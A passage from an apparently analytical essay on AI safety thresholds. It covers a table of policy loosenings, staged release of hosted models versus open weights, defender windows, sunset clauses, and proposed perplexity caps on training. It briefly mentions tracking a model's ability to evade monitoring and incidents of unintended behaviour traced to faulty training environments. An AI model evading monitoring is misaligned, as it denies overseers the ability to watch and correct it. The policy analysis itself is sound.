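| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little risk | Reasoning only | No |
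| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold | Tighter | New kind of misuse | Reasoning only | No |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment and some future safeguards | Looser | Competition, bad incentives | Long explanation, first Risk Report | No |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic introduces regular Risk Reports | Tighter | Transparency | First Risk Report | No |
| Mar 2026 | New York removes distilled models | Looser | Consistency with California | Reasoning only | No |
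| Apr 2026 | Anthropic clarifies its research threshold | Unclear | Ambiguous wording | Reasoning only | Revised in July |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains power to order outside reviews | Tighter | None stated in the changelog | None | No |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revises its novel weapons threshold | Unclear | Better match to the threat | Reasoning only | No |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic narrows its research threshold | Looser | Better match to runaway progress | Reasoning only | No |

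Nine of the 16 changes (56%) loosened the rules, five tightened them, and two are hard to classify. Counting the four things Anthropic gave up in February separately (the pause, future security, the lower research threshold, and nuclear and radiological risks) raises the share that loosened the rules to 12 of 19 (63%). If we instead leave out the two changes that only added oversight, the share is nine of 14 (64%).

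No company cited better defences in society as its reason for any of the nine loosenings. Two rested on a judgement that the danger was smaller than the company had assumed, which is the other good reason to loosen. Two were responses to competitors, two to the burden or inconsistency of regulation, and two to problems of measurement and definition. OpenAI came closest to citing defences in its decision on persuasion, but it was referring to its own usage rules.

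So far, the extra time from thresholds has rarely produced the kind of information expected under the asymmetry argument, or at least companies and governments have rarely cited it. However, eleven of the sixteen changes in the table are Anthropic's, partly because it documents its revisions so thoroughly. The table would not include a company that weakened its filters without telling anyone.

The wording of the rules also understates how cautious companies have recently been. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay was voluntary and came nine months after the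 company dropped its commitment to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that includes mandatory testing and limits on the speed of AI progress. His call partly answers Williams and Freund, who had argued that a company so worried about its competitors should push harder for rules that bind them all.

The record gives some reason to doubt that a cautious threshold will become permanent. In the worked example, a high enough chance of permanence made it better to loosen at once. Company thresholds have shown little sign of becoming permanent, since Anthropic changed its policy eight times in under three years and never needed anyone else's permission. Laws are slower to change, but New York amended its law within months of passing it. However, no one in the table has yet restored a rule after loosening it.

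## Staged loosening: taking the reversible steps first

Loosening some rules is much easier to reverse than loosening others, because a developer can switch off a hosted model but can't recall published weights. A regulator who suspects that a capability threshold is too strict can therefore start with changes she could undo, and decide about the rest after seeing the results. This keeps most of the option value of waiting and lets some users benefit sooner.

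### What a developer can withdraw at each step

Özcan and colleagues argue for releasing models in tiers, with more openness only after a developer has demonstrated safety. The tiers form three main steps when ordered by how easily the developer could reverse them.

| Step | What the developer can still withdraw | What it can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users on hosted access | The model, any user's account, any ability it decides to filter | Software flaws and methods that users have already learned about |
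| All users on hosted access | The same, although banned users may return under other names | The same from far more people, and any models trained to imitate its answers |
| Open weights | Its own download page | The model |

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 and restored them 19 days later, showing that hosted access is reversible. Many defenders thought the shutdown was a mistake, but restoring access ended it.

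The main exception is theft, because someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can publish them, skipping straight to the last step. A developer therefore needs good security before it admits even the first vetted users.

Vetted access can be worth allowing when general access is not. In the earlier worked example, holding for a year was worth 72 and a year of hosted access for everyone was worth 82 − 0.2h, where h is the harm done in that year if defences are inadequate. Suppose that vetted users would receive 2 of the 10 units of first-year benefit, and would do harm v if defences are inadequate. Starting with them is worth

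2 + 72 − 0.2v = 74 − 0.2v,

which beats holding if v is below 10. Opening the model to everyone is better still if that adds less than 40 to the harm.

The calculation overstates how much the regulator learns from vetted users, because it assumes they teach her as much as the public would. A group of security companies can show her what skilled and honest people do with a model, but she learns how criminals try to get around its filters only when access widens. Even then, hosted use doesn't show what people could do after removing the safeguards from the weights, so somebody has to test an altered version before the developer publishes them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

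### GPT-2, Mythos and Kimi K3

Commey calls the release of GPT-2 the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions. It released the others over the following months. The largest came out 264 days after the announcement, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay had already lost much of its effect in August, when two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the largest version.

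OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest. Each stage put weights on the internet, so the company could have stopped at any point but could not have withdrawn what it had already released. That was a reasonable risk with a model as weak as GPT-2. It is hard to tell what the delay achieved, because if the model was harmless, there would have been the same lack of misuse had OpenAI published everything on the first day.

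Anthropic took the most reversible step first when it released Claude Mythos only to selected organisations in April 2026, since it could have cut off any of them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let them use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 to everyone on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The order was sensible, but eleven days is too short to learn much. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. A hosted stage also has option value only if the developer is willing to cancel publication of the weights because of what it learns during that stage.

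### Whether a head start became protection

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described a "defenders window", which OpenAI defines as a limited period when the best AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful offensive abilities spread. Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders manage to use such a period.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws its models have found. In a critical review covered by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 4,866 flaws that had been reported to the software's maintainers and another 217 marked as fixed, only about 4% of the total.

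How poor this result is depends on how long the maintainers have had. If flaws took an average of 0.4 years to fix, which is Commey's illustrative figure for how long defenders need, about 19% would be fixed one month after the report and 46% after three months. Repairs have gone much more slowly than his baseline assumes, unless nearly all the reports were just days old.

The 4% could understate the protection, because maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, some reports may be wrong or trivial, and the 217 may include the most dangerous flaws. It could also overstate the protection, because a fix protects nobody until people install it. Still, the count shows that finding flaws quickly isn't enough. Giving the same maintainers a stronger model would probably lengthen their queue, unless it also wrote fixes they could trust and apply quickly.

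Commey's suggestions for making a head start useful include funding patches and supporting their installation. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check reports of flaws found with AI, rank them and send them to the right defenders. It has started receiving and ranking reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed.

The backlog of unrepaired flaws is a reason to delay publishing the weights of a model like Mythos, because attackers could use the weights to find many of the same flaws. It's a weaker reason to keep the model from other defenders, some of whom might help with the repairs.

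### A half-year window

A simple example shows how much depends on the speed of repairs. Suppose that defenders need 0.4 years on average to put protection in place, that sophisticated adversaries need six months on average to find a substitute, and that the developer publishes the weights after half a year. These inputs are illustrative. The yearly rates are 2.5 for defenders and 2 for adversaries, so by Commey's formula the chance that defenders finish in time is

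2.5 / 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.50.

There is a 40% chance that adversaries find a substitute first. In the remaining 10% of cases, neither group has finished when the weights come out.

| Window | Average time defenders need | Chance they finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven days | 0.4 years | 7% |
| Half a year | 0.4 years | 50% |
| One year | 0.4 years | 55% |
| No closing date | 0.4 years | 56% |
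| Half a year | 0.2 years | 69% |
| Half a year | 2 years | 14% |

Doubling the window adds five percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed adds 19. If the Glasswing ledger is a fair guide to how slowly maintainers work, the last row may be more accurate than the second.

Commey recommends tying publication to milestones instead of a date. In this example, that could raise the chance of success only from 50% to 56%, because it helps only when neither group has finished by the half-year mark. If adversaries have already found a substitute, waiting for the milestone keeps the model from other defenders without delaying those adversaries. Waiting may still be right if the weights would help many less capable criminals, but someone has to reconsider the decision.

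### A higher burden of proof for irreversible steps

A regulator can approve a reversible step on weaker evidence than an irreversible one. Suppose that a year of hosted access would bring benefits of 10 either way, but would also do harm of 20 if defences are inadequate. If the chance of inadequate defences is p, hosted access is worth 10 − 20p on average, so it's worth allowing if p is below 50%. In the original example, publishing the weights at once was the right choice only if that chance was below about 3%. A regulator who is unsure of the chance but confident that it lies between those two thresholds can therefore reasonably approve hosted access while refusing publication.

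A high burden of proof guards against premature loosening, but a developer can game it by testing its model half-heartedly and reporting that the model can't do much. Opponents of a release can game it too, by asking for more certainty than any test could provide, which would turn a cautious threshold into a permanent ban. Both tactics are harder if the regulator fixes the tests and pass marks before anyone sees the results, and has outsiders run the tests.

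Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the government to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* puts the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Putting this burden on the government is easier to defend for a hosted model, because a court that acts late can still have the model withdrawn. If a developer publishes weights, the evidence needed to persuade the court may arrive after the files have spread.

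### Named triggers for review

The regulator can also list in advance the events that would make her reconsider. Commey suggests four:

- another country's developer publishes new weights
- the cost of running models falls sharply
- people are found removing a model's safeguards
- defenders fail to put promised protections in place.

When new foreign model weights appear, a restriction may no longer delay anyone important, so reviewing it then guards against keeping it too long. Missing protections are a reason to postpone the next step, so checking for them guards against loosening too early. Cheaper models can be a reason either to keep a restriction or to loosen it. They let more people afford an attack, but they also let more people afford substitutes for what is restricted, which reduces what the restriction achieves.

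A company that wants looser rules can exploit the trigger for foreign weights by announcing that a foreign model is just as good and demanding the freedom to match it. In 2002, the American government relied on industry's predictions about substitutes to raise its computer export limit, and those predictions proved premature. A trigger should therefore start a review, not change the threshold automatically. The review should establish who can use the foreign model and for what.

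### Restrictions that expire

Legislators can also write a restriction that lapses after a set period unless they renew it. Existing laws mostly provide for review, as California's does every year, but officials can review a rule and change nothing. With an expiry date, legislators have to justify keeping the rule. If the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land had come up for renewal every five years, its supporters would have had to explain several times why a limit on speed was better than a limit on noise.

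Expiry dates keep restrictions from lasting too long, but they risk lifting them too early. A company that opposes a rule can let it lapse by delaying the renewal vote, without showing that the danger has passed. A divided legislature may cause the same delay on its own.

The worked example can be used to compare the two risks. Suppose that without an expiry date there's a 40% chance that the restriction becomes permanent whatever the evidence shows, which makes holding worth 0.6 × 72, or about 43. An expiry date removes that risk but brings a chance e that the rule lapses after a year before anyone has learned whether defences are adequate. Loosening blindly at that point is worth 10, so holding with an expiry date is worth

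(1 − e) × 72 + e × 10 = 72 − 62e.

The renewal process has to be more reliable when a mistake could do more harm. If the possible loss is 400, the expiry date is an improvement as long as e is below about 46%. If the possible loss is 1,000, e has to be below about 16%.

A legislature can reduce the danger of a restriction lapsing by specifying in advance what happens when it does. Limits on hosted access could end on the expiry date, while publishing the weights would still require approval. If the legislature missed a vote, only hosted access would loosen, and the government could restrict it again.

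### Lighter duties instead of removal

When a danger has become manageable, a regulator can drop the burdensome safeguards and keep some of the lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and testing new models. This guards against loosening too early because she can still find out if she was wrong, and the developer still has people who know how to run the tests. It also reduces the harm of restricting for too long, because it frees users from filters they no longer need.

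Reports can become a formality if developers publish long documents that leave out whatever would embarrass them. A large company may also support reporting duties it can easily afford because a smaller rival can't. A regulator can check for omissions by running some of the tests herself, and can reduce the disadvantage to small developers by exempting those whose models show no dangerous abilities.

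Lighter duties work much better for hosted models than for published ones. If a report reveals a problem with a hosted model, the developer can add a filter the same week. A report about published weights can warn defenders and inform the next release, but the developer can't recall the weights.

### Limits that rise as safeguards improve

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed an industry-wide rule of staged loosening for both training and releasing more capable models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower perplexity is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor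 AI had reached a specific milestone.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

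Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a ceiling that rises with the evidence, but their proposal doesn't give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, since it gives no number that a developer could exceed, but it is unfair to the idea of a rising ceiling.

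The condition for loosening would be better than most of the reasons companies have given since 2023, which seldom concerned whether the danger had fallen, but it is still incomplete. Passing the milestone would be a good reason to continue training but a poor one to publish weights, because a developer might become very good at monitoring its own models while hospitals and software maintainers remained unprepared for what other people would do with them.

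### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. He accepts that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but objects to using loss alone as a limit.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his figures, which show that loss can be a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 compared with 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

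Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and says it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

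He also proposes tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The measures could work together. A developer can forecast loss before paying for a training run, so a limit on loss can stop a model from being built. A capability test comes later but measures the danger more directly, so it is better for deciding who may use the model.

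OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's main objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's published perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in those years. Scores also depend on how a developer splits text into pieces and on the data it uses, so a limit shared across developers would require a standard test.

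Progress under a fixed limit would probably be slower, though. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, or 52% as fast (95% range: 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity might therefore roughly halve the speed of progress.

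Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models, especially if a cap pushed developers to work harder on everything it didn't cover. If it does, a gain that now takes a year would take about 1.9 years. Defenders could use the extra time, but even a limit that was never raised would have to be combined with others to prevent a dangerous ability.

### What builds up behind a limit

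Raising a limit can also have a larger effect than the change in the number suggests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using fully. If the limit then rose, they could catch up very quickly. Someone could also leak or steal the methods in the meantime.

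Suppose that all the progress a cap prevented could be used as soon as the cap was lifted. On Ivanov's figures, a year under the cap would hold back 13.3 − 6.9 = 6.4 points. Removing the cap in one step could release about half a year's normal progress suddenly, just when people had become used to a slower pace. Raising it in small steps would give people time to test the new models after each step. This is a reason to loosen slowly even when the regulator is confident that some loosening is justified.

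Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates a backlog of this kind, but they still favour the proposal. They think a backlog does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They would like the limits to cover improvements in training methods too, and they want competent auditors because perplexity is easy to manipulate. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

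### Who would decide when a limit rises

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops in its offices, almost the same access as its own risk staff, and the freedom to publish what they found. Amodei also asked the American government to mediate or narrowly permit safety talks between competitors, because companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

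The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make some of this compulsory. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Someone other than the developers would then check the limits and have the power to impose them, both of which are missing from OpenAI's plan. The bill would also prevent a careful American company from being put at a disadvantage by American rivals that carry on.

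Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. In July, open models trailed closed ones at cyberattacks by four to seven months, so an open equivalent of today's best models could well exist before the government could limit anything. If a later limit stopped American models from improving for longer than that lag, foreign open models might catch up, unless their developers had depended on learning from American models. Once they did, the limit would mainly delay the companies that obeyed it.
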